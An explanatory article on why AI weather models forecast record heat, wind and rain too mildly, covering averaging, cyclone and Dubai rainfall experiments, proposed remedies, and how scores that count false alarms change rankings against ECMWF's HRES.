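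Zhang and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction, towards milder conditions. If the networks behaved arbitrarily beyond the old records, some forecasts should be far too hot and others far too cold. Extrapolation can therefore explain the mild forecasts only if something also pulls them back towards familiar values. Researchers found such a pull in an experiment with tropical cyclones, described below.

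### Averaging

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AI models trained to minimise average error tend to smooth out fine detail such as sharp peaks in wind. Suppose, for example, that a gust 10 m/s stronger than the surrounding wind will hit one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal probability for each.

| Forecast | Expected sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Full gust in one of the two cells | half the time 0, half the time 100 + 100, so 100 on average |
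| No gust | 100 |
| Half a gust in both cells | 25 + 25 = 50 |

The best forecast by this measure is a 5 m/s gust in both cells, even though it is certain to be wrong. Meteorologists say a misplaced peak incurs a "double penalty" because the forecast is wrong both where it predicted the peak and where the peak occurred.

The same effect can be worked out for temperature. Let *y* be the anomaly that occurs, meaning the difference from the normal temperature for that place and time, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *s*². Let *f* be a perfect conditional-mean forecast of *y*. The remaining error *y* − *f* is then unrelated to the forecast, because otherwise the forecast could be improved. The variance of the outcome is therefore the variance of the forecast plus the mean squared error (MSE):

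$$s^2=\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{MSE}$$

The covariance of *f* and *y* equals Var(*f*), or *s*² − MSE. For normally distributed quantities, the average forecast in all cases with outcome *y* is

$$E[f\mid y]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)}{s^2}\,y=\frac{s^2-\mathrm{MSE}}{s^2}\,y$$

Subtracting *y* gives the bias for events of that size:

$$\mathrm{bias}(y)=-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{s^2}\,y$$

Although the forecast is correct on average for each value it predicts, it is too mild on average when the outcome is extreme. An anomaly of 12 K can follow a forecast of 11 K that was too low or a forecast of 13 K that was too high. Forecasts of 11 K are more common, so most 12 K anomalies follow forecasts that were too low.

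Now let *g* be a single realistic run, like one from HRES, whose temperatures vary as much as real ones do. Its variance is *s*², so

$$\mathrm{MSE}=2s^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{bias}(y)=-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2s^2}\,y$$

For the same MSE, the realistic run has half the bias of the conditional mean.

For example, the MSE might be 2.25 K² (an RMSE of 1.5 K), the standard deviation *s* 4 K and the heat event 12 K above normal. These numbers are plausible for a forecast a few days ahead, but they aren't measurements.

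| | Conditional mean | Single realistic run |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on all days | 1.5 K | 1.5 K |
| Bias on 12 K events | −1.7 K | −0.8 K |
| RMSE on 12 K events | 2.2 K | 1.7 K |

Two forecasts that are equally accurate overall can therefore have quite different errors on extremes, even if neither extrapolates poorly. Multiplying every anomaly in the conditional-mean forecast by 1.08 removes most of this difference by making the forecast vary as much as real temperatures do. Its bias on 12 K events shrinks to −0.9 K and its RMSE on them to 1.7 K, while its RMSE on all days rises only from 1.50 to 1.53 K.

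The formula also applies to Pangu-Weather and FuXi, although their developers trained them on absolute error, because the median and the mean are the same in a normal distribution.

The realistic run's smaller bias depends on the assumption of equal MSE. If that run were based on the same information about the coming weather as the conditional mean, its MSE would be twice as large (4.5 K²) and its average bias on 12 K events would also be −1.7 K. Averaging therefore explains an advantage for HRES only where HRES, without smoothing, has about the same overall error as the AI models. This was roughly the case for GraphCast's two-day temperature forecasts on the coarse grid used by Van Velthoven and colleagues.

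### How well averaging fits the measured errors

The bias from averaging depends on how far the weather is from normal, whereas a ceiling on forecasts would have no effect until the temperature passed the old record. The table uses the same illustration, with an old record 10 K above normal. The last column assumes a model that is perfect except that it can never forecast a temperature above the old record.

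| Event, relative to normal | Bias from averaging | Bias of a realistic run with the same MSE | Bias from a strict ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 K, no record | −1.1 K | −0.6 K | 0 K |
| 10 K, equals the old record | −1.4 K | −0.7 K | 0 K |
| 12 K | −1.7 K | −0.8 K | −2 K |
| 15 K | −2.1 K | −1.1 K | −5 K |

Averaging would add 0.14 K to the bias for each extra kelvin of margin. The steepest measured heat curve rises by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 K per kelvin, which is five or six times as steep and much closer to the ceiling's slope of 1. For averaging to produce a slope of 0.7 with the same *s*, the RMSE on all days would have to be about 3.3 K. The AI models' errors two days ahead were much smaller.

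This is evidence against averaging as the only cause, but the illustration is too simple to rule that out. It assumes the same forecast uncertainty everywhere, while some places and weather patterns are much harder to predict than others. Records with large margins probably come disproportionately from these harder cases, which would make the curve steeper. The measured curves also use minimum margins, and the average margin can rise faster than the minimum.

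The lead times are a stronger clue, because averaging should matter least in short forecasts, when few outcomes are still possible. If both kinds of forecast had an RMSE of 0.5 K, their biases on a 12 K event would differ by only 0.1 K, compared with 0.8 K at an RMSE of 1.5 K. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at short lead times. They take the AI models' difficulties in short forecasts as a sign that unprecedented weather itself is the problem.

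Another possible reason for a wide gap early in the forecast is the mismatch between ERA5 and HRES-fc0. It favours HRES on ERA5's records and is present from the start, whereas ordinary forecast errors take days to grow. But HRES also led when every model was compared with the same reference, so the mismatch can't fully explain the gap.

The other reason is that AI forecasts can be smoother than their lead time requires. GraphCast's developers trained it on runs of up to three days, and the same network makes every six-hour step. If smoothing reduces the error on day 3, training can favour a network that already smooths in the first six hours. Neural networks also tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones, a tendency called "spectral bias". *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of extreme rainfall,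 found that forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi contained too little small-scale variation only one day ahead. The shortfall was largest for rain but also affected wind.

The bias runs in the same direction across event types, regions, lead times and years. Zhang and colleagues consider this strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation, but averaging would also produce this pattern, because it pulls forecasts towards normal wherever an event happens and whatever causes it.

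Wessel and colleagues examine the effect of averaging more directly by comparing HRES with the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. On record heat, HRES was hotter than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller RMSE. Both forecasts come from physics-based models, so a neural network's trouble with extrapolation can't explain the difference. Wessel and colleagues attribute it to HRES being a single run, which is not pulled towards the mean.

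But that can't be the full reason. If HRES were interchangeable with the ensemble's members and the ensemble represented the uncertainty correctly, HRES would be hotter than the average in only about half of the records, for the same reason that forecasts with equal information are equally biased. In 2022, however, the ensemble ran on a coarser grid than HRES and forecast records too rarely. HRES also has the same grid as HRES-fc0, the reference for this test. Resolution and systematic errors probably explain part of the 80%, and they may also contribute to the gap between HRES and the AI models, whose 0.25° grid is coarser still.

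### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Changing only a model's training data is a more reliable way to test extrapolation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one.

The team measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They took the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and removed every global snapshot in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed 25% of the data and roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories. They then trained FourCastNet separately on the remaining data and on four other versions of the data set, five times each from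 different random starting values, which gave 25 models.

The team tested the models on the 20 cyclones of 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, and treated these storms as Category 5. Each of the 25 models forecast the storms from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
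| A random 25% of snapshots, but none with strong cyclones | About the same |
| All snapshots with strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Only those with strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Storms there intensify, usually less than with the full data |
| Only those with strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Storms there intensify, but less than with the full data |

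When a forecast started about a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well on the first day, but the intensification they predicted then slowed sharply. When the forecast started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours, their forecast pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Almost all forecasts from models trained with strong cyclones fell below 970 hPa.

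Averaging can't explain this difference, because every version had the same design and minimised the same error. Nor can the amount of data, since removing a random 25% of it did not make the forecasts worse. The models also made similar forecasts of storm tracks, ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The forecasts went slightly beyond the 988 hPa limit but no further, similar to the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues describe.

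However, the experiment may overstate how badly AI models extrapolate from an ordinary archive. Sun and colleagues also removed the two snapshots before each strong cyclone, because training compared each forecast with the next two steps. The models therefore never trained on a tropical storm as its pressure fell below 988 hPa, only on storms that stayed above it. A network that fits those data well should forecast that intensification stops near 988 hPa. The real archive has few very strong storms, but it includes the snapshots in which they became strong.

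FourCastNet somewhat underestimated the strength of Category 5 storms even when its training data included them. Sun and colleagues suggest that the rarity of such storms or smoothing may be the cause. In either case, a forecast can be too mild even when the model doesn't have to extrapolate.

The results for single ocean basins suggest that the models can apply what they learn in one region to another. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong cyclones there did about as well as those trained on everything. This seems to work only if the storms are similar. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Temperature contrasts drive those storms, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

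### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

Learning from other regions may explain one of the AI models' best-known successes with unprecedented weather. On 16 April 2024, ERA5 had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours over a box of 100 by 100 km around Dubai. The most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. The rainfall study by Sun and colleagues compared the forecasts:

| Model and lead time | Highest 12-hour rainfall forecast |
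|---|---|
| GraphCast, 5 days | over 50 mm |
| AIFS, 5 days | over 50 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days | over 40 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day | 44 mm |

None of these models had a hard cap at the local record of 33 mm, since even FuXi forecast 44 mm one day ahead. Five days ahead, FuXi forecast only 25 mm for the same storm, which shows how strongly lead time can affect the amount. The two forecasts came from models with the same training data, so a fixed limit on rainfall can't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute the low five-day forecast largely to smoothing.

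They considered whether GraphCast could have forecast the storm by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai or by learning from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call "translocation". The data from 20° to 50° north contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more.

To find out which it was, the team trained GraphCast further on altered data. They limited rainfall to 30 mm in 12 hours in all similar storms outside the Dubai area and left the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 mm, whereas the change should have made little difference if the model had extrapolated from local storms. It still forecast the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its average scores over 72 other forecasts from 2024 hardly changed.

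This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The altered data still contained the strong storms, but paired them with too little rain. The extra training therefore trained GraphCast to predict only 30 mm of rain even from very wet air, which is different from giving it no examples of such storms.

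The same study found that GraphCast was too mild even when it did not need to extrapolate. In five of the heaviest rain events of 2020–2023 from storms of this type, ERA5 had 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Averaging would produce this pattern, especially in cases chosen for their heavy rain. The rarity of such storms in the training data may also have contributed.

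ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm well, so the storm doesn't show that AI models are better at forecasting unprecedented rain. ECMWF reported in its newsletter that its AI model, AIFS, put the rain in roughly the right region but forecast a much smoother rainfall field with lower local peaks, though the highest was still above 100 mm.

In October 2026 the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth publicised this research in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, an article about learning from other regions. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review from November 2026, explains that weather that breaks records in one place may have many counterparts elsewhere in a global model's training data.

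This makes the 2020 results harder to explain by extrapolation. Many of those records were local and monthly, so the training data should include similar weather from other regions or seasons. If the AI models could always use those examples, their forecasts should have been too mild only for records that were extreme by global standards. Either the models transfer less between regions for temperature and wind than GraphCast did for rain in Dubai, or much of their bias has another cause. Splitting the records by whether similar weather exists anywhere in the training data would help show which is right.

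In *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) describe a rainfall experiment that would test extrapolation more directly. They train one network on a detailed climate simulation of western Europe and a second on the same simulation with the heaviest rainfall masked. They then compare how much rain each network produces in its rarest events with the amounts in the full simulation. Because the reference is a simulation, its extremes are known exactly, which avoids the disagreements between ERA5 and HRES-fc0.

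### Proposed remedies

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data. A physics-based climate model can simulate far more weather than the roughly four decades of ERA5 data used to train the AI models, including heatwaves hotter than any in those data. In ensemble boosting, researchers restart the climate model many times from a point shortly before a simulated extreme, making tiny changes each time. Some of the new runs become more extreme than the original. Rare-event sampling is similar, but researchers repeatedly drop the runs that seem to be heading for ordinary weather and copy those that seem to be heading for an extreme.

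Sun and colleagues propose using a fast AI model to choose which runs to continue, while a physics-based model simulates the extremes. These extremes could then go into the AI model's training data. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI model with a climate model called PlaSim in this way. The physics-based model matters because generative AI models can deteriorate when trained repeatedly on their own output.

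*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a way to create extremes by altering real storms. Hakim and Agrawal use a weather model that can calculate how any small change in the starting state would affect the forecast, and they adjust that state step by step until the storm becomes extreme. Small changes to the starting state put Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, on a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal got similar results for four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data, among other purposes.

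The evidence that adding extreme events to the training data improves forecasts is still indirect. Zhang and colleagues cite the cyclone experiment, in which FourCastNet did much better when its training data included strong storms, but those storms came from ERA5. Simulated storms could carry over a climate model's errors, and Sun and colleagues note that it is difficult to place artificial cyclones in realistic global weather.

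A simpler option is to give rare events more weight in training. This can help with extremes that are in the training data but not with those missing from it. It also moves the forecast away from the conditional mean, so it may produce more false alarms.

Hybrid models keep some physics. In one design, a physics-based model calculates the large-scale flow and a neural network replaces the approximate formulas for clouds and other small processes. In another, training penalises a network for breaking physical laws. The cyclone experiment gives some reason to doubt that the second design would help much with unprecedented storms. In a tropical cyclone, the wind at a given distance from the centre should roughly balance the pressure difference and the effects of rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. Training on strong cyclones made its intensity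 forecasts much better without noticeably improving the balance.

A looser combination did well in at least one case, the July 2023 floods in northern China. Researchers ran WRF, a physics-based model for a single region, with conditions at the region's edges from Pangu-Weather instead of GFS, the main US global model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that forecasts of areas with 400 mm of rain stayed useful for 8.5 days instead of 3, as measured by the threat score (hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms). Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast rain, so it supplied the large-scale weather, which it predicts well, and WRF calculated the extreme rainfall. The result covers only one flood, and the comparison was with GFS rather than ECMWF's model.

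Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and Engelke are also working on AI models, possibly hybrids, that would forecast extremes better.

The last suggestion from Zhang and colleagues is to borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how likely values are beyond the range of the data. For many kinds of data, the amount *d* by which values exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follows

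$$P(Y-u>d\mid Y>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi d}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where *β* sets the typical size of the excess and *ξ* the shape of the tail. A negative *ξ* means there is an upper limit, which is common for temperature. With *β* = 1 K and *ξ* = −0.1, for example, the excess can never pass 10 K, and 2.8% of the values above the threshold exceed it by more than 3 K.

Statisticians can estimate *β* and *ξ* from moderately extreme values and then calculate the probability of values that nobody has observed. On its own, the formula describes how often extremes occur over many years, not whether one will occur on a particular day. A forecast could use it only if *β* and *ξ* depended on the current weather, and the forecast would then give a probability for each possible temperature instead of a single value.

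## How the ranking changes when false alarms are counted

HRES had the smallest errors on records that occurred, but that comparison ignores most cases in which a model forecast a record that didn't occur. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that includes these false alarms, HRES ranked last at longer lead times. Their October 2026 comparison, co-written by Zhang, the lead author of the original study, reproduces the original finding when it uses the original kind of score. The ranking changes because the scores treat misses and false alarms differently.

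### The forecaster's dilemma

A supermarket that checks its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries sold out will conclude that the forecasts were too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) mentions such a case and explains that this happens even if the forecasts are well calibrated. Anyone who knows about the check can do well in it by always forecasting high sales. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017).

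They illustrated it with 10,000 simulated cases in which the outcome varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One third of the variance is predictable and the rest is chance. A "perfect" forecaster forecasts exactly the predictable part, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
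| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's overall error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist has the smaller error on the highest outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, because a value that high is mostly due to chance. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2.

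Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist forecaster loses even on the highest outcomes once the predictable part of the outcome is large enough. Smaller exaggerations still improve the score on those outcomes. In the earlier illustration, a forecast a few days ahead has an RMSE of 1.5 K, and temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 4 K. On the hottest 5% of days, a conditional-mean forecast would be about 1.2 K too cool, so adding 1 K to every forecast would improve its score on those days and worsen it on the rest.

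The score is even easier to exploit for records. Suppose the old record is 39 °C and new records beat it by 1 K on average. A useless forecast of 40 °C for every hour of the month would then have the lowest RMSE on records that is possible without other information. If the margins followed an exponential distribution, that RMSE would be 1 K at every lead time.

### The safeguards in the original study

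Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the dilemma and wrote that the error on records should not be the only criterion. As safeguards besides the precision–recall curves, they offered the RMSE over all weather and a test that selects cases by what the models forecast.

The models had similar RMSEs across all weather, so none can have exaggerated heat or wind everywhere. But this RMSE can't detect exaggeration confined to rare cases. Suppose a model issued one false heat record for every real one, so that false records occurred in 0.09% of cases, and each added 10 K² to the squared error. The mean squared error would rise by only 0.009 K², which would raise an RMSE of 2 K to 2.002 K.

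As the other safeguard, Zhang and colleagues compared errors in the cases where both HRES and the operational variant of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors, although far fewer cases qualified.

Selecting days by their forecast is a sound method. If a forecast is well calibrated, days with a forecast of 40 °C should average 40 °C, so the selection doesn't make the forecast look too mild. The selection puts a single realistic run like HRES at a disadvantage, because the weather that follows its most extreme forecasts is usually less extreme. HRES's smaller errors are therefore good evidence that it forecasts the value more accurately when both models forecast a record.

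But the test covers only cases where both models forecast a record, so it leaves out most of the false alarms that separate them. In 2022 HRES forecast 152 heat records over land for every 100 that occurred, and operational GraphCast forecast 60. Even if HRES had also forecast all of GraphCast's 60, the test would drop HRES's other 92. It would also drop every record that either model missed.

Requiring two forecasts also weakens the calibration guarantee. On a day when GraphCast forecasts 40 °C, an HRES forecast of record heat may reflect information that GraphCast lacks. The average temperature on such days can then be above 40 °C, which makes GraphCast look too cool even if it is well calibrated on its own.

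Selection rules like this can also be manipulated. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems only when one of them forecasts at least 20 mm of rain. That system's operators could avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Nobody designed GraphCast to do this, but a model that rarely forecasts records also limits a test of shared forecasts to cases in which its own signal is strong.

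### A score that includes false alarms

Biegert and colleagues kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the score. They scored HRES, Aurora, and the operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on forecasts from 708 start times in 2022, at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. All four models started from ECMWF's real-time state and were compared against HRES-fc0 as the reference. They used the same record thresholds, 0.25° grid and restriction to land outside the Antarctic region as the original study.

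The outcome-weighted error is the mean squared error over observed records only, which is the square of the original study's measure. HRES again generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error.

The threshold-weighted error, which Taggart introduced, covers every case but looks only at values beyond the record. Let *r* be the old record, *f* the forecast and *o* the outcome. For heat and wind, the penalties are:

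| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit: *f* and *o* both above *r* | (*f* − *o*)² |
| Miss: only *o* above *r* | (*o* − *r*)² |
| False alarm: only *f* above *r* | (*f* − *r*)² + 2(*f* − *r*)(*r* − *o*) |
| Neither above *r* | 0 |

Now compare a miss with its mirror image, using an old record of 39 °C. In the miss, the forecast is 37 °C and the temperature reaches 41 °C. In the false alarm, the two values are swapped. Both errors are 4 K, but

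$$\text{miss}=(41-39)^2=4\ \mathrm{K}^2$$

$$\text{false alarm}=(41-39)^2+2\,(41-39)(39-37)=4+8=12\ \mathrm{K}^2$$

For any distance *a* on either side of the record, the false alarm's penalty (3*a*²) is three times that of its symmetric miss (*a*²).

Taggart's analysis of decisions explains the factor of three. In it, each of many users acts if the forecast passes a personal threshold. A user regrets the decision if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and the regret is proportional to the distance between the threshold and the outcome. Adding up the regret over all thresholds gives the ordinary squared error, apart from a constant factor. The threshold-weighted error includes only the regret of users whose thresholds lie beyond the old record.

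In both cases above, the users affected have thresholds between 39 and 41 °C. In the miss, the observed temperature is 41 °C, on average 1 K above their thresholds. In the false alarm, it is 37 °C, on average 3 K below them.

If either the forecast or the observed temperature is *a* above the record and the other is *b* below it, the penalty for a false alarm is 1 + 2*b*/*a* times the penalty for a miss. When *a* is 1 K and *b* is 4 K, the ratio is 9. The ratio grows with *b* because the penalty for a false alarm increases the cooler the day turns out to be, while the penalty for a miss doesn't depend on how low the forecast was.

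This asymmetry arises because the threshold-weighted error is "consistent" for the mean, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the conditional mean. Statisticians want scores to have this property. As an example, suppose there is a 40% chance of 42 °C and a 60% chance of 36 °C, and the old record is still 39 °C. The table gives the expected scores, in K², for three forecasters who know only these odds.

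| Forecast | Squared error, all cases | Outcome-weighted error | Threshold-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, 38.4 °C | 8.6 | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| Always 42 °C | 21.6 | 0 | 16.2 |
| 42 °C or 36 °C at random, with the right odds | 17.3 | 21.6 | 8.6 |

The forecaster who always predicts the extreme does best on the outcome-weighted error, while the threshold-weighted error is lowest for the one who forecasts the average, which under these odds is never a record. The random forecast resembles a single realistic run and does worse than the forecast of the average on all three measures, so HRES's lead on observed records must also come from better information or from forecasting records too often.

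In the 2022 data, HRES had a much larger threshold-weighted error than all three AI models at longer lead times. Aurora generally had the smallest error for heat, cold and wind. Pangu-Weather generally had the largest outcome-weighted error, but at longer lead times its threshold-weighted error was often smaller than those of both HRES and GraphCast.

Pangu-Weather's improvement is a reason to doubt that the new ranking shows which models are most useful. A model that never forecast a record would have no false alarms, and each miss would add to its error only the square of the margin by which the record was broken, so its score could be quite good. Biegert and colleagues say that the threshold-weighted error arguably favours models trained on squared error, because both errors are consistent for the mean.

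### Misses and false alarms in 2022

In the table, the miss rate is the share of observed records that the model missed, and the false-alarm ratio is the share of its forecast records that didn't occur. Frequency bias is the number of forecast records divided by the number observed. These three columns combine all five lead times. The last column gives the share of each model's threshold-weighted error that comes from false alarms.

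| | Miss rate | False-alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heat** | | | | |
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |
| **Cold** | | | | |
| HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 | 35% |
| Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 | 9% |
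| Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 | 10% |
| **Wind** | | | | |
| HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 77% |
| GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 | 33% |
| Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 | 28% |
| Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 6% |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 53 correctly and gave 99 false alarms. GraphCast forecast 30 correctly and gave 30 false alarms, and Aurora forecast 27 correctly and gave 11 false alarms. HRES predicted many more of the records, but about two in three of its heat alarms were false.

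False alarms dominate HRES's threshold-weighted error because they are numerous and each one adds a lot of error. For heat, HRES had about twice as many false alarms as misses, but the false alarms contributed 13 times as much to its error. The average false alarm therefore added about six times as much error as the average miss, well above the factor of three for symmetric cases. The contribution of false alarms also grew strongly with lead time, which is why HRES fell behind mainly in the longer forecasts.

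HRES forecast about as many cold and wind records as occurred, so its lower miss rates for these records can't come from forecasting too many overall. For wind, HRES had both a lower miss rate and a lower false-alarm ratio than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Some of this advantage probably comes from the cells where HRES-fc0 is always windier than ERA5.

The heat result also depends on the area tested. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, HRES's frequency bias for heat fell from 1.52 to 0.36, so it forecast far too few heat records instead of too many. Aurora then had a smaller outcome-weighted error than HRES on observed heat records at every lead time, although it forecast fewer than half as many heat records. HRES kept its lead for cold and wind in the global test, but it still had the largest threshold-weighted errors at long lead times.

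### Scoring what a forecast could reveal

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026) introduced the threshold-weighted potential score (twPCRPS), which statistically corrects each model's forecasts before evaluating them. The score therefore doesn't penalise a steady bias that a weather service could easily remove. The calculation has four steps, repeated for every model, variable, grid cell and lead time.

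1. Subtract the record for the relevant month from each forecast and each outcome. For cold, reverse the sign, so that a positive value always means a record.
2. Sort the cases by forecast and estimate a probability for every possible outcome. The only condition is that a higher forecast can't give a lower chance of exceeding any given value.
3. For every margin above the old record, compare the estimated probability of exceeding it with what happened, square the difference and add up the results.
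4. Average over all cases, including those without a record.

The second step uses isotonic distributional regression. The invented example below applies it to the simplest question, whether a record occurs at all.

| Forecast relative to the old record | −5 K | −4 K | −3 K | −2 K | −1 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a record occur? | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Estimated probability of a record | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
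| Squared error of the probability | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A record followed the forecast of −3 K but not the higher forecast of −2 K. This is the wrong way round, so the method gives both cases their average, 50%. The model never forecast a record, yet its highest forecast gets a probability of 100%. It loses points only because two cases were in the wrong order. The full score repeats this for every margin *z* above the record. If *p*(*z*) is the estimated probability of exceeding the record by more than *z*, the score for one case is

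$$\int_0^\infty \big(p(z)-I(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

where *I*(*z*) is 1 if the outcome exceeded the record by more than *z* and 0 otherwise. The result is in kelvin or metres per second, and lower is better.

The June study applied this score to forecasts from 702 start times in 2020, on a global 1.5° grid. For monthly records, GraphCast did better than HRES at every lead time from 1 to 10 days and for every variable tested (temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall). FuXi was also among the best models in most cases. The ranking changed little between ordinary weather and records, so the AI models showed no sign in this test of losing their advantage in unprecedented weather.

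This test scored all models against ERA5, which the AI models had also started from. The statistical correction can remove a steady difference between ERA5 and HRES's starting state, but not one that changes from day to day. The researchers therefore repeated the test with operational variants and used ECMWF's real-time analysis as the reference. GraphCast still generally did better than HRES on records, while Pangu-Weather did so mainly for low pressure and strong wind. GraphCast's variant had trained on data from 2020, which may have helped it.

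The 2022 comparison avoids that overlap, and the AI models did less well in it. HRES had the best potential scores at short lead times. GraphCast and Aurora overtook it for cold at medium and long lead times, and Aurora was best for heat at ten days. For wind, the differences between the models shrank with lead time. HRES's advantage in short forecasts therefore doesn't depend entirely on ignoring false alarms or on how often each model forecasts a record.

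Several differences could explain why GraphCast did better in the 2020 test, including the year, the grid, the reference and the area. The area seems to matter, because when Biegert and colleagues included the oceans and Antarctica in their 2022 test, GraphCast and Aurora generally had the best potential scores. HRES led only for cold and wind at short lead times.

### Separating calibration from information

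To find out why the scores disagree, Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted error into three parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}+\text{miscalibration}$$

Uncertainty is the error of a forecast that always gives the average outcome, so it is the same for every model. Discrimination is how much a model improves on that forecast once its values are statistically corrected, and it measures how much information those values contain. Miscalibration is the error that the correction removes.

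The models had fairly similar discrimination, although Pangu-Weather consistently had the least. Discrimination declined with lead time for all of them. Most of the difference between HRES and the AI models came from miscalibration, which rose sharply for HRES as lead time increased. Aurora tended to have the lowest miscalibration.

High miscalibration sounds like a fault in HRES, but here it has a narrow meaning. A forecast counts as calibrated if days with a forecast of 40 °C average 40 °C. The conditional mean has this property, while a single realistic run usually doesn't. Let *g* again be the temperature in such a run, measured from normal, with the same variance *s*² as real temperatures. For normally distributed temperatures, the average outcome after a forecast of *g* is

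$$E[y\mid g]=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2s^2}\right)g$$

If temperature had a standard deviation of 4 K and the forecast RMSE were 1.5 K, forecasts of 12 K above normal would be followed by temperatures averaging 11.2 K above normal. If the RMSE rose to 4 K at a longer lead time, that average would fall to 6 K above normal. The run would still show realistic weather, but its extremes would often come at the wrong time or place. Some of HRES's growing miscalibration would therefore appear in any single realistic run, even one from a flawless physics-based model.

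A user who reads HRES's forecast as the most likely temperature still faces that error. At long lead times, an HRES forecast of record heat is better treated as one possible outcome than as a prediction to act on directly.

### Why potential skill can be hard to use

The potential score measures how informative a model's output could be after a correction, which is sometimes useful to a forecaster. If forecasts just below the warning level have often preceded extreme heat, a forecaster can issue a warning without waiting for a higher value. But the correction is fitted to the same year on which it is tested, using outcomes a forecaster would not yet have.

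This matters most where there are few records to fit, because fitting a correction to one or two records in hindsight is much easier than predicting the next one. In the 2020 data, heat records occurred in only 34% of grid cells, with about three per affected cell, and wind records in 19%, with about 1.3 per affected cell.

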